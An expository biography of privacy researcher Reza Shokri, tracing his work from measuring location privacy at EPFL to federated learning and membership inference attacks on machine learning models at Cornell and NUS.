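# Reza Shokri: a professional biography, from location privacy at EPFL to machine learning privacy at NUS

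## Education, academic posts and the question behind the research

Reza Shokri is a computer scientist who works on data privacy. He studies how much an outsider can learn about people from the data they share, or from machine learning models built on that data. He is a Dean's Chair Associate Professor at the National University of Singapore (NUS) and heads its Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning Lab. In much of his work, he builds attacks that try to recover hidden personal information, and uses their success to measure how well a system protects people. He did this first for phone location traces, and later for machine learning models, which can retain details of their training records.

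Since 2025 he has also worked at Google. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (Tao and Shokri, October 2025) lists both NUS and Google Research as his affiliations, as does NUS's *Professor Reza Shokri Honoured with ACM CCS Test-of-Time Award*. The entry *Reza Shokri* on The Org, an online directory of company staff, lists him as a Senior Staff Research Scientist at Google from May 2025. It also lists his NUS post as ending that month, but the October paper gives his NUS address, and the university's staff profile, *Reza Shokri*, lists him as Dean's Chair Associate Professor. The latest course on his own page, also titled *Reza Shokri*, is from the second semester of 2024–25, so May 2025 may be when his regular teaching ended, not his appointment.

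His recent work includes AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a paper on what such agents disclose and to whom, cites a Google Research report that Shokri co-authored on open problems in agentic privacy and security. The post on that report is dated 5 October 2026 in Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention*.

### From Tehran to Lausanne

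In the acknowledgements of his doctoral thesis, *Quantifying and Protecting Location Privacy*, Shokri (2013) thanks his undergraduate supervisors, Naser Movahedinia and Behrouz Tork Ladani, for introducing him to computer networks and to security. He then took a master's degree at the University of Tehran under Naser Yazdani, in the Router Laboratory. The Org lists the subject as computer software engineering. So he came to privacy from networking, and his doctoral work also began there, with mobile phones and the services that receive their location.

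He wrote that doctorate at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, under Jean-Pierre Hubaux, and presented the thesis, no. 5622, on 8 March 2013. The jury consisted of Matthias Grossglauser as president, Hubaux as thesis director, and George Danezis, Jean-Yves Le Boudec and Vitaly Shmatikov as examiners. Shokri thanks Danezis as a collaborator and had already published with Le Boudec, but the earliest joint paper with Shmatikov on Shokri's page dates from 2015, after Shmatikov had become his postdoctoral host. Hubaux wrote in the preface that the committee had nominated the thesis for the Patrick Denantes Prize, which the school awards for its best doctoral thesis.

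### Zurich, the United States and Singapore

Between his thesis in March 2013 and his time at Cornell, Shokri worked in Switzerland, a period that short biographies tend to omit. RSA Conference's *Reza Shokri*, for instance, mentions only that he was a researcher at Cornell before he joined NUS. *Prolonging the Hide-and-Seek Game* (Theodorakopoulos, Shokri and colleagues, 2014), a paper for a workshop held on 3 November 2014, gives his affiliation as ETH Zurich. The Org lists postdoctoral posts at both EPFL and ETH Zurich but dates neither, so the ETH post probably falls between the thesis and the autumn of 2014.

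The Org lists him at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York, from October 2014 to July 2017. He still appeared under ETH's name at the workshop a month after that start date, most likely because authors set their affiliations when they submit the final text, weeks before the event. He also worked with Shmatikov at the University of Texas at Austin, where Shmatikov had taught before moving to Cornell Tech. The Org omits Austin, and its dates leave no gap for a separate post, so the timing has to be inferred. He was most likely there during the first year or so of the period listed for Cornell Tech, around 2014–2015.

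Shokri joined NUS as an assistant professor in August 2017, according to The Org. His teaching changed along with his research. He lists courses on the algorithmic foundations of privacy in 2017–18, inference attacks in 2018–19, adversarial machine learning in 2019–20, and trustworthy machine learning from 2020–21. He also lists the department's general course on computer security.

NUS also made him a Presidential Young Professor, a named appointment for early-career academics that he held alongside his assistant professorship. Sources give different start dates. The text of his NUS profile gives 2018–2023, but the list of honours below it gives 2019. OECD's *Reza Shokri* gives 2019–2023. The Org applies the title to his whole time as a junior professor, from August 2017 to January 2024, probably because it merges the honour with the job. An award made in one year and taken up in the next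 would explain the university's two dates, but this is a guess.

SCAI's *Reza Shokri* (2023), a speaker profile from the Singapore Conference on AI, still lists him as an assistant professor on 4 December 2023, and The Org lists him as Dean's Chair associate professor from January 2024. He also worked part-time at Microsoft, from June 2023 to December 2024 according to The Org. NUS calls him a visiting research professor there, while The Org calls him a visiting research scientist. He kept his post at NUS throughout.

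### Committees and public service

Outside the university, Shokri is an academic member of the Expert Group on AI, Data and Privacy at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). At the 2023 Singapore Conference on AI, he was a "sherpa", a diplomatic term for someone who prepares a summit's business. NUS Law's page *Reza Shokri* also lists him as an academic fellow.

Most of his service has gone into refereeing. Computer scientists publish their main results at conferences, and a programme committee of researchers decides which papers get in. Shokri's own list, which he marks as outdated, includes these:

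- the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2023, plus a co-chair's role in 2021 on its shadow committee, which gives newer reviewers practice
- the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in 2017 and every year from 2019 to 2022
- the Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Symposium six times between 2013 and 2020, plus the chair, shared, of its "hot topics" workshop in 2013 and 2014

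The smaller committees reflect his change of field. Those up to 2018 include wireless security and game theory for security, while those from 2020 include deep learning and security, and privacy-preserving machine learning.

Shokri sat on the committee for the Caspar Bowden Award, which honours research on privacy-enhancing technologies, in 2015, 2016, 2019, 2021 and 2022. He won the award himself in 2018. In 2021 he also helped choose the winner of a privacy award run by CNIL, the French data protection authority, and Inria, the French national institute for computing research.

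### The basic ideas

An *inference attack* is an attempt to work out hidden personal information from data or outputs that the attacker can see, with no need to break into anything. Suppose a phone reports its position to a restaurant app under a made-up name. The phone's location at night is probably the owner's home, and a home address is often enough to identify the owner. Shokri warned that the same location record also exposes habits, interests and relationships, and that the companies holding it have little incentive not to examine it.

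*Obfuscation* means hiding, blurring or falsifying data before sharing it. Theodorakopoulos and colleagues illustrate it on a grid, where a user moves from square (3,4) to (4,3) and then to (4,2), while her phone falsely reports (3,3), (3,2) and (3,1). The attacker in their model can still infer the squares where she probably was, because he knows her usual movements and how the software picks its false squares. They assume he knows this much because they follow Claude Shannon's maxim that designers should expect the enemy to know the system. Obfuscation also makes apps less useful, since an app that receives the wrong square recommends the wrong restaurants.

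Shokri's later work uses terms from machine learning. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Developers train it by feeding it examples, the *training data*, and adjusting the parameters until its outputs fit those examples. They want the model to also do well on examples it has never processed. *Overfitting* occurs when a model fits the quirks of particular training records, so that it does markedly better on its training data than on new data of the same kind.

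A model might give the right answer with 99% confidence on records from its training data and with 70% confidence on others (the numbers are invented). Anyone who can query the model and see its confidence can then make a good guess at which records were in the training data. This is called *membership inference*, and if the training data came from the patients of an HIV clinic, membership reveals a diagnosis. Tao and Shokri call such attacks the current standard for quantifying privacy in machine learning, and attribute the attacks' success to memorisation, models' tendency to retain parts of their training data.

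*Differential privacy* starts from the defender's side. It is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data changes the probabilities of an algorithm's outputs only slightly. An algorithm M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

At ε = 0.1, one person's participation can make an output at most about 10.5% more likely. At ε = 5, it can make an output up to about 148 times as likely, so the guarantee alone ensures very little privacy. Designers usually meet the condition by adding random noise, and more privacy requires more noise.

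The great attraction of differential privacy is that its guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows. Shokri nevertheless set it aside in 2013, reasoning that the noise must go on totals computed over many people, whereas each phone contacts a location service alone. Other researchers had by then begun to adapt the idea to single locations, and in 2014 Theodorakopoulos and colleagues discussed the resulting version, geo-indistinguishability, as a rival approach. Shokri returned to the more usual form of differential privacy in his work on machine learning, where a training set pools many people's records.

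In *federated learning*, several parties train one model together without sharing their raw data. Each party uses its own records to work out how the current model's parameters should change, and sends only those changes. A server typically combines them into a new model, and the cycle repeats. Shokri calls this "sharing without sharing", according to NUS. The changes can still leak information about the private records used to compute them, so an early design by Shokri and Shmatikov capped the size of the changes and added differentially private noise.

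### How can privacy loss be measured?

Shokri says he is interested in methods to "quantitatively measure the privacy risks of data processing algorithms". In his thesis, he explained why he thought measurement had to come first. By 2013 there were many schemes for protecting location data, but their designers evaluated them with different metrics and often gave an incomplete description of who the attacker was and what he knew. Shokri argued that this left no sound way to compare how well the schemes worked, and that an incomplete description of the attacker could lead to a wrong estimate of the user's privacy.

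His solution in the thesis was to define a person's privacy with respect to a particular attacker. To measure it, the analyst has to specify what the attacker already knows, what he observes and what he is trying to find out. The analyst then carries out the inference attack and compares the guess with the truth. A larger average error means more privacy. In the grid example, an attacker who guesses (4,3) when the user is at (4,2) is off by one square.

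Measuring privacy by running an attack gives a result that depends on the attack. A weak attack makes a leaky system look safe, and a stronger one developed later can reverse that conclusion. Differential privacy has the opposite weakness, since its bound covers the worst case and the real leakage may be far smaller. With a simple enough model of how people move, an analyst can compute the attacker's best strategy, which mostly removes the dependence on a particular attack. This isn't possible for large machine learning models, which is one reason Shokri and his students have kept replacing their own attacks with stronger ones.

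Researchers have also not settled what the attack should look for. Tao and Shokri object to the usual practice of giving each passage of a language model's training text a single membership score, because the private information in a passage tends to sit in a few words. They scored each token (a word or a piece of one) separately. An auditor relying on passage scores would have ranked two passages as the most memorised, although the model had mainly memorised the harmless text in them. In one, the average score was 0.451 across all tokens but only 0.243 across the private ones, such as those in an email address and a phone number. In the other, the averages were 0.440 and 0.182.

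## Measuring and protecting location privacy at EPFL

Shokri set out his idea of measuring privacy by the attacker's error two years before his thesis, in *Quantifying Location Privacy* (2011). He wrote the paper with Theodorakopoulos, Jean-Yves Le Boudec and Jean-Pierre Hubaux, and all four worked at EPFL at the time. It proposed a way to compare existing location-privacy protection mechanisms, which obfuscate a user's location or replace her name, rather than a new mechanism. In 2009 and 2010, Shokri, Hubaux and others had argued from common-sense examples that the usual measures of location privacy were inadequate. The 2011 paper tested that claim on real traces.

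### From anonymous traces to named people

The framework divides the map into regions and time into steps, so a person's trace is a list of regions, one per step. The attacker receives traces with altered locations and with pseudonyms in place of names. He knows the rules of the mechanism that altered the traces, but not the random choices it made.

The attacker starts by building a mobility profile of each user from old traces and from facts such as a home address. The profile is a Markov chain, a table that gives the probability that a user who is now in region i will be in region j at the next step. Old traces usually have gaps, so he needs the table to fill them, but he also needs complete traces to estimate the table. He handles this with Gibbs sampling, in which he fills the gaps using the current table, draws a new table from the completed trace, repeats this many times and averages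 the tables. A single table ignores the difference between a morning and an evening commute. The attacker could use a separate table for each part of the day, but the paper uses one for simplicity.

Next, he matches traces to people. He computes how likely each user was to produce each trace, then looks for the one-to-one matching that is most likely overall, because giving each user the trace that fits her best could assign one trace to two people. Twenty users allow about 2.4 × 10^18 matchings, but a standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best one without trying them all.

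After matching each trace to a user, the attacker computes the probability that the user was in each region at each time step. He uses reports from before and after that step, so hiding one location does little good if the surrounding reports reveal it. He can also reconstruct the user's most likely route or estimate how often two people met.

### Being sure and being right

Shokri and colleagues separated three qualities of the attacker's answer that earlier work had tended to confuse. *Accuracy* is how closely his computed probabilities match those that the evidence really supports, and he can improve it with more computing. *Certainty* is how far the probabilities concentrate on one answer. The usual measure of it is entropy, which is zero when he is sure and highest when all answers look equally likely. *Correctness* is how close he gets to the truth, and the authors argued that only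 this determines the user's privacy. They measured it by the expected estimation error:

expected error = Σₓ p(x | o) × d(x, x_c)

Here o is what the attacker observed, p(x | o) is the probability he gives to answer x, x_c is the correct answer, and d is the distance between x and x_c. The distance can be in kilometres, or it can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

Suppose an attacker assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three regions where a user might be. The entropy is about 1.3 bits whichever region she is in. If the distance is 0 for the correct region and 1 for any other, the expected error is 0.4 if she is in the first region, 0.7 if she is in the second and 0.9 if she is in the third, perhaps because she broke her routine that day. The attacker can compute the entropy, but only an evaluator who holds the real traces can compute the error, because it depends on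 where she actually is.

This measure can overstate a user's privacy when an attacker is confident but mistaken. If he places her in the wrong hospital, he has still learned that she was in a hospital. Shokri's later paper *Privacy Games* (2015) acknowledged that wrong guesses can do harm, and left it to the user to define a distance that reflects this.

### Twenty vehicles around San Francisco

The team built the attacks into a program called the Location-Privacy Meter and put it online. The designer of a new mechanism could describe its rules to the program and see how well it stood up. (Shokri's group later gave the name Privacy Meter to its software for machine learning models.)

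For the 2011 tests, Shokri and his co-authors picked 20 vehicles at random from traces recorded in the San Francisco Bay Area. They took each vehicle's location every five minutes for eight hours (96 time steps) on a grid of 40 regions. They shuffled the names, merged neighbouring regions, and hid each location with a probability between 0 and 90%. To simulate the strongest attacker, they built the attacker's profiles from the same traces he was trying to reconstruct. A real attacker would have older or less complete data, so the tests probably understate the privacy that these mechanisms give in practice.

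Hiding and merging helped most against an attacker trying to locate one user at one moment. They interfered less with estimates of how often two users met or how many were in a region. The authors welcomed this because someone studying traffic could still use the data. Their view seems fair for head counts but too favorable for meetings, since whom a person meets can be as private as where she goes.

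Shokri and his co-authors then compared their measure with two popular ones. The first was *k-anonymity*, under which a person is protected if she is indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. In the experiment, k was the number of users who were inside her reported area and whose own reported areas covered it. The results showed that k can both overstate and understate privacy. If she and nine others all report the same single region, k is 10, but anyone who can pick out her trace knows where she is. If she is alone in a large merged area, k is 1, though the attacker may have little idea which part of it she is in.

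Entropy did better but nearly always underestimated privacy, by up to a factor of five. Part of that gap arises because the 2011 paper divided entropy by its maximum for 40 regions. On that scale, an attacker who considers eight regions equally likely scores only 0.56, though he is wrong 87.5% of the time. The scale doesn't explain why the attacker's error ranged from 0.6 to 1 among cases with the same entropy of 0.6. Entropy alone therefore couldn't show which of those users had better protection. The paper called the correlation between both measures and the attacker's success unsatisfactory. In the abstract of his thesis, Shokri went further and called them uncorrelated, but the paper's weaker claim fits its data better.

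### A game between user and attacker

A measure of privacy can also guide the design of protections. In *Protecting Location Privacy* (2012), Shokri, Theodorakopoulos and colleagues looked for the obfuscation rule that gives a user the most privacy for a given loss of service quality. This is difficult because the best rule and the best attack depend on each other. Carmela Troncoso, then at KU Leuven in Belgium, joined the 2011 team for this paper.

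They treated the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and responds. The user leads by committing to a rule f(r′ | r), the probability of reporting region r′ when she is in region r. The attacker knows this rule and her profile ψ(r), how often she uses the service from each region. From each report, he makes the guess r̂ that minimises his expected error. The user has to choose a rule that protects her location against that best response while keeping the average loss of service quality below a limit Q.

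It turns out that a linear program can find the rule. This is a standard kind of optimisation problem, in which the goal and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Write e(r′) for the share of the attacker's total error that comes from report r′. The program maximises the sum of all e(r′), subject to

e(r′) ≤ Σᵣ ψ(r) × f(r′ | r) × d(r̂, r), for every report r′ and every guess r̂,

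Σ ψ(r) × f(r′ | r) × q(r′, r) ≤ Q, summed over all r and r′,

where q is the loss of quality from reporting r′ instead of r. The rule's probabilities must also add up to 1 for each true region. The first constraint brings in the attacker. Because e(r′) can't exceed the error from any possible guess, it can't exceed the error from his best one. A second linear program computes the attacker's optimal strategy and arrives at the same level of privacy.

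Suppose a user is at home with probability 0.8 and at a clinic with probability 0.2, and each report or guess counts only as right or wrong. The attacker can believe every report and be wrong as often as the reports are false, or always guess "home" and be wrong 20% of the time. So if at most 10% of reports may be false, his error can't exceed 10%, and the user can reach that figure by reporting "home" on half of her clinic visits. If the limit is 20%, she can always report "home", which raises his error to 20%. A higher limit doesn't help her, because he can still always guess "home".

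Shokri and his colleagues tested the optimal rule on 11 people in Lausanne, using a month of their daytime locations. They divided an area of about 15 by 8 kilometres into 300 regions and built the profiles from the 30 most popular ones. They compared the rule with a common method that randomly reports either the true region or one of its nearest neighbours, and held both to the same limit on quality loss. In one illustration, both reported the wrong region about 87% of the time, but the common method kept its false reports close to the user, while the optimal rule spread them over most of the map, including places where she often went.

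The optimal rule gave every user more privacy against the best attack than the other method did, and its advantage was largest when the quality limit was tight. At the loosest limit, the two methods did equally well. As in the clinic example, each user's privacy had a ceiling that depended on how predictable she was. The paper plots the results for individual users and gives no average gain, so it is hard to say how much a typical person would benefit.

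One of the paper's curves shows how a weak attack can make a defense look stronger than it is. When the quality limit was loose, the common method seemed to give more privacy than the optimal rule, but only because the authors had tested it against a weaker attack, the Bayesian one from their earlier work.

The 2012 rule handles each report separately, which is reasonable only if the user contacts the service occasionally. Shokri, Theodorakopoulos and Troncoso extended the game to frequent reports in *Privacy Games Along Location Traces* (2016). In one of their examples, a phone reports a random square from the three-by-three block around the user, who moves at most one square per step. A single report leaves the attacker with nine possible squares, but combining it with the previous report can cut these to four. If the phone reports (1,1) and then (4,4), the user must have moved from (2,2)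 to (3,3), so the second report also reveals the user's earlier location. In the extended game, the rule can account for past and future false locations when choosing each one.

### What if the attacker knows something else?

All these results depend on what the designer assumes the attacker already knows. Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues raised this objection to both the expected-error measure and the 2012 mechanism in *Geo-Indistinguishability* (2012). Users often can't tell what an attacker knows, and they may face several attackers who know different things.

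The clinic example shows how much this can matter. The user can also reach an error of 0.2 with 20% false reports by telling the truth whenever she is at the clinic and reporting "clinic" a quarter of the time when she is at home. By expected error, this rule is as good as always reporting "home". Suppose the attacker finds out that she may have an appointment today, so that home and clinic are equally likely. If she always reports "home", he learns nothing from the report and is wrong half the time. Under the other rule, he can believe every report and be wrong only 12.5% of the time.

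Andrés and colleagues proposed a guarantee that doesn't mention the attacker's knowledge. A mechanism satisfies ε-geo-indistinguishability if, for any two true locations x and x′ and any report z,

Pr[z | x] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × Pr[z | x′].

This form of differential privacy takes distance into account, so the closer two places are, the harder it must be to tell them apart. In the paper's main example, a given report can be at most 4 times as likely from one place as from another 200 metres away, and at most 16 times as likely if they are 400 metres apart. The phone meets the condition by adding random noise to its position, and 95% of its reports then land within 690 metres of the user. The guarantee weakens with use, since n independent reports multiply ε by n. In the clinic example, the rule of always reporting "home" satisfies the condition even at ε = 0, but the other rule fails at every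 ε because she never reports "home" from the clinic.

They also compared their mechanism with the 2012 one, using Shokri's measure and setting both to the same loss of quality. Theirs did better when the designer of the 2012 mechanism had assumed that the user was equally likely to be anywhere. The 2012 mechanism did best when its designer had assumed the right probabilities, which the attacker also knew.

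Shokri replied in *Privacy Games*, which he wrote alone at the University of Texas at Austin. He accepted that expected error isn't robust to attackers with arbitrary knowledge, but argued that the differential guarantee is also incomplete. It limits how much a report adds to what the attacker knows, but doesn't measure how close the attacker's guess will be to the user's true location. If the user in the clinic example always reports "home", her reports reveal nothing, but the attacker still guesses right 80% of the time.

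Shokri's solution was to require both geo-indistinguishability and a minimum expected error for the attacker. Geo-indistinguishability is a set of linear constraints, so he could combine the two requirements in a linear program that finds the rule that reduces service quality the least. He tested this on 10 Lausanne users, with many combinations of the two requirements. The joint mechanism always gave as much privacy, measured by the attacker's error, as the better of the two single-guarantee mechanisms.

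In the experiments, the joint mechanism lost as much utility as the differential guarantee alone, which always lost more than the expected-error guarantee. The abstract therefore overstates the result when it says that the joint mechanism loses no more utility than either guarantee alone. A user who cared only about expected error could have had the same level of it with much less utility loss, but her protection would have been less robust. When Shokri gave the attacker extra evidence about users' most visited places, such as home and work, the attacker's error fell under both single-guarantee mechanisms, but it fell further under the one designed only for expected error.

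This answers the objection only in part. Shokri conceded in a footnote that no mechanism can guarantee a minimum error against every attacker, because an attacker might already know the secret from elsewhere. His method guarantees a minimum error against an attacker who knows what the user thinks has leaked, and it limits what any attacker can learn from the report itself. He thanked Konstantinos Chatzikokolakis, who helped develop the rival approach, for "very useful discussions". Researchers kept debating the choice of guarantee, as the title of *Is Geo-Indistinguishability What You Are Looking for?* (2017) suggests.

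### Recognition

In his preface to the thesis, dated January 2013, Hubaux called it "the first convincing contribution that quantifies location privacy" and singled out the game model and the software. He was praising his own student, but he also noted that one of the underlying papers had been runner-up for the 2012 PET Award, a prize for research on privacy-enhancing technologies. He didn't name the paper, but it was probably the 2011 framework, since the game paper came out only in October 2012.

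Ten years after publication, the framework won the Test-of-Time Award of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which goes to papers with a broad and lasting impact on research and practice in computer security and privacy. According to NUS's announcement (2021), the four authors received the award at a virtual ceremony on 24 May 2021. By then Shokri was working on machine learning, and he described the problem in general terms as the need for a measure of leakage that works consistently across many kinds of system. Theodorakopoulos recalled that the team had wanted to compare all the mechanisms others had proposed, and that viewing attackers' various goals as one kind of inference had exposed flaws in some of those mechanisms. Hubaux hoped that the work would improve the risk assessments that European data protection law requires.

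The authors also believe that their approach has influenced how researchers protect location data and assess the risks of genomic and medical data, according to *IEEE Security and Privacy Test-of-Time award* (2021), from Cardiff University, Theodorakopoulos's employer. Some independent evidence supports the claim about location data. When Andrés and colleagues wanted to show that their rival mechanism worked, they measured it by the attacker's expected error.

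## Moving to machine learning with Vitaly Shmatikov

Shokri published his first paper on machine learning in 2015, the same year as *Privacy Games*. He wrote it with Vitaly Shmatikov, his postdoctoral host, and a Swiss postdoctoral fellowship paid for part of the work. Shmatikov is probably the main reason Shokri changed subject, though this is an inference. Shmatikov had already co-written papers on inferring people's data from the changing outputs of a recommender system and on keeping large computations private. The change was gradual, and Shokri kept publishing on location privacy until 2016.

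### Training together on separate data

*Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (Shokri and Shmatikov, 2015) starts from the problem that law and confidentiality often stop hospitals from pooling their records. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, works best on large and varied data, so a hospital that trains a model only on its own records may get one that fits its own patients but does badly on other patients.

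The standard training method is stochastic gradient descent. The computer takes a few examples, works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error, and moves the parameters in the direction that reduces it. Some parameters move much more than others, so Shokri and Shmatikov proposed that participants exchange only some of the changes. In each round, a participant does the following:

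1. He downloads the latest parameters from a central server.
2. He trains the model on his own data for one pass.
3. He subtracts the old parameters from the new ones to get the changes.
4. He uploads a chosen fraction of the changes, either the largest ones or a random selection of those above a threshold. He first caps their size and can also add noise.

The server adds the changes to its own copy of the model. Participants can take turns or work at their own pace, and at the end each has a model they can use without showing anyone their inputs.

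The authors tested this on two sets of images, 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) and 100,000 house numbers from Google Street View (SVHN). They simulated 30, 90 or 150 participants and gave each a random 1% of the images. The paper's introduction reports these accuracies:

| Training | Handwritten digits | House numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All data pooled | 99.17% | 92.99% |
| Sharing 10% of parameters | 99.14% | 93.12% |
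| Sharing 1% of parameters | 98.71% | 89.86% |
| Each participant alone | 93.16% | 81.82% |

The paper's introduction presents the two middle rows as results of cooperation, but they match a later table for selective gradient descent, the building block in which a learner updates only a fraction of the parameters at each step. The paper gives the results for many participants only as curves, which show a similar pattern. Accuracy came close to that of pooled training when participants took turns, and sharing even 1% was more accurate than training alone.

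Four months later, McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) introduced the name "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed their method with phones in mind. In each round, a random selection of phones train the model, and the server averages the results. They cited Shokri and Shmatikov's paper as related work that shared their interest in privacy and in sending less data, but noted that its evaluation was limited and that it ignored differences between users' data. That criticism is fair, because the photos on real people's phones differ much more from one person to the next than random 1% samples of one dataset do.

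Shokri and Shmatikov published an early version of federated learning with privacy as its main purpose, but the name and the averaging method for phones came from Google. NUS School of Computing's *Reza Shokri Named VMware Early Career Faculty Award recipient* (2021) therefore gives him too much credit when it describes his decentralised designs as "now widely deployed in industry as federated learning".

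### Did the updates keep the data private?

Uploading only 1% of the changes doesn't guarantee privacy by itself. The paper's formal protection was differential privacy, but its charts plot accuracy against the privacy budget ε for each uploaded parameter, from 0.001 to 100. This is a problem because one training record can influence every parameter, so the guarantee for that record depends on the total budget.

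The convolutional network for handwritten digits, which the charts use, has 105,506 parameters. A participant who uploads 10% of them sends about 10,550 values per pass. At a budget of 1 per parameter, ε comes to about 10,550 for a single pass, which is too high to guarantee any useful privacy. Even the smallest budget on the charts gives a total of about 10.6 per pass, and training takes many passes. Shokri and Shmatikov labelled the charts correctly and explained how they split the budget, but a reader who mistakes the numbers on the axis for the usual ε will think the protection is far stronger than it is. They also reported that training together with noise beat training alone when many participants shared a large fraction of their changes, but the total ε is highest when that fraction is large.

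Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, called this ε "very large" and attacked the system using Shokri and Shmatikov's code. Their attacker is a participant who wants to see what another participant's private class of images looks like, such as the face behind a label. He trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, until the shared model assigns its images to that label. Then he adds these fakes to his training data under a different label. The victim's next round of training has to separate the real face from the fakes, which puts finer details of the face into the shared model.

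In one test, 40 honest participants each held photos of one person, and an attacker with no photos reconstructed a victim's face even when the participants added noise. With two participants, the attack worked at privacy budgets of 100 and 10 per parameter. It failed at 0.01, but the shared model also learned nothing at that budget.

Hitaj and colleagues called collaborative deep learning "fundamentally broken", though they stressed that their attack doesn't violate differential privacy. The noise is meant to hide whether any single photo was in the training data, not what ten photos of the same person have in common. They thought that protecting all of a user's data as one unit would stop the attack, but they didn't know how to build a practical system that did so.

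When he reached this attack in his lecture slides, Shmatikov (2017) put a question mark after "Privacy is broken" and then asked whether inference breaches privacy at all. His doubts fit an argument from his next major paper with Shokri, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, in which Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) had objected to earlier attacks that reconstruct a typical member of a class. If every image in a class shows the same person, a typical image will look like that person, but if the class is mixed, it will look like nobody in particular. Since all handwritten 3s look alike, a reconstructed 3 will resemble the training images whether or not any of them leaked.

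This is a good answer to Hitaj and colleagues' results on digits, but it is less convincing for their results on faces. If all the images in a class come from one person's phone, she has good reason to mind that a stranger can generate an image of her face.

Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* that the 2015 design could also leak local data to a server that follows the rules but examines what it receives. They proposed an encrypted version.

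### Guessing who was in the training data

With the membership inference paper, Shokri asked more precisely what a model leaks. If a model trained on patients' records shows that a visible trait is associated with a disease, anyone can draw conclusions about people with that trait, including people whose records were not in the training data. No useful model could prevent this. Shokri and his co-authors wanted to know what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else. Marco Stronati and Congzheng Song joined Shokri and Shmatikov for this work at Cornell, and the team presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2017.

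Genetics researchers had answered a similar question in 2008 by showing how to tell whether a person's DNA was in a mixed pool. The survey *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020) credits Shokri and his co-authors with the first such attack on machine learning.

Their attacker has the complete record of the person he is interested in. He can send the model records and see its confidence in each possible answer, but he can't look inside it. He also doesn't know how the model treats its own training records, so he builds imitations for which he does know:

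1. He trains several shadow models on data similar to the target's. If a company's online service built the target, he uses the same service.
2. He queries each shadow model with its own training records and labels the outputs "in". He then queries it with an equal number of other records and labels those outputs "out".
3. He trains an attack classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart.
4. He queries the target with the record he is interested in and passes the output to the classifier.

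Suppose a shop's model sorts customers into three shopping styles, and gives confidences of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 for Ana's record and 0.61, 0.27 and 0.12 for Ben's. If most of the shadow outputs that resemble Ana's came from training records and most of those that resemble Ben's didn't, the attack classifier will label Ana a member and Ben a non-member. Another style might be so easy to recognise that even customers who weren't in the training data get 0.97, so the team trained a separate attack classifier for each class.

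The attacker needs data to train the shadow models, and Shokri and his coauthors tried several sources. The attacker might have similar real records, perhaps with errors in them, or know only how common each feature is. If he has neither, he can start from a random record and keep changing it until the target model classifies it with enough confidence. This took an average of 156 queries per record for the shopping data.

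### Results on Google's and Amazon's services

At the time, both companies offered services that trained a model on a customer's data without showing how. The team used these services to train models on shopping histories, hospital stays in Texas, Foursquare check-ins in Bangkok, handwritten digits and US census records. They also attacked neural networks they had trained themselves, some on CIFAR, a standard collection of small photos.

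Half of the records in each test were members, so guessing would give 50%. Most of the results are for *precision*, the share of records labelled as members that really are members. *Recall* is the share of members that the attack finds, and *accuracy* is the share of all records, members or not, that it labels correctly. These are some of the results for Google's service:

| Data (number of classes) | Model's accuracy on training data | Model's accuracy on new data | Attack's precision |
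| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping (100) | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Shopping (50) | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| Shopping (10) | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Check-ins (30) | 100% | 67.3% | 67.8% |
| Hospital stays (100) | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Handwritten digits (10) | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% |
| Census (2) | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |

The paper's introduction uses the word "accuracy" more loosely. The 94% it reports against Google's shopping model and the 74% against Amazon's in its default setting are median precisions across the 100 classes. Recall was close to 100% for both. The difference matters more for the attack that used only synthetic data from the target. The introduction gives its accuracy as 90%, but the detailed results show a precision of 89.6% and a recall of 52.6%, which works out to an accuracy of about 73%. That attack was usually right when it called someone a member, but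 it missed nearly half of the members.

Precision also depends on what share of the people tested are members. The attack wrongly flags about 7% of non-members for Google's 100-class shopping model. At that rate, if ten of 1,000 people were members, it would find nearly all ten but also flag about 68 others.

Overfitting explains much of the pattern, but not all of it. The census model was about equally accurate on its training records and new ones, and the attack against it did no better than guessing. But the check-in model had a slightly larger gap between training and test accuracy than the 50-class shopping model, and the attack's precision against it was 18 points lower. Amazon's shopping models also had larger gaps than Google's but leaked less. Shokri and his coauthors thought that the type of model also matters, and that a model with more classes has to remember more about its training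 data.

They also tried several defenses on their own neural networks. Without a defense, the attack was 92% accurate on the shopping data. Rounding the confidences to one digit lowered this only to 89%, while giving just the predicted class lowered it to 66%. They also tested *regularisation*, which here means penalising large parameter values during training. A moderate penalty cut the attack's accuracy to 77% and raised the model's own from 66% to 72%, because it reduced overfitting.

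The paper calls the attack robust against these defenses, but this understates the effect of regularisation. On the shopping data, the strongest penalty brought the attack down to 53% while the model lost only three points of accuracy. The paper's claim fits the hospital data better, where bringing the attack down to 52% cut the model's accuracy from 55% to 35%.

Later work showed that the attack could be simpler. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Liwei Song, Shokri and Mittal mostly used a method from other researchers that labels a record as a member if the model's confidence in it is above a threshold. They noted that this method comes close to the accuracy of a neural network trained on shadow models.

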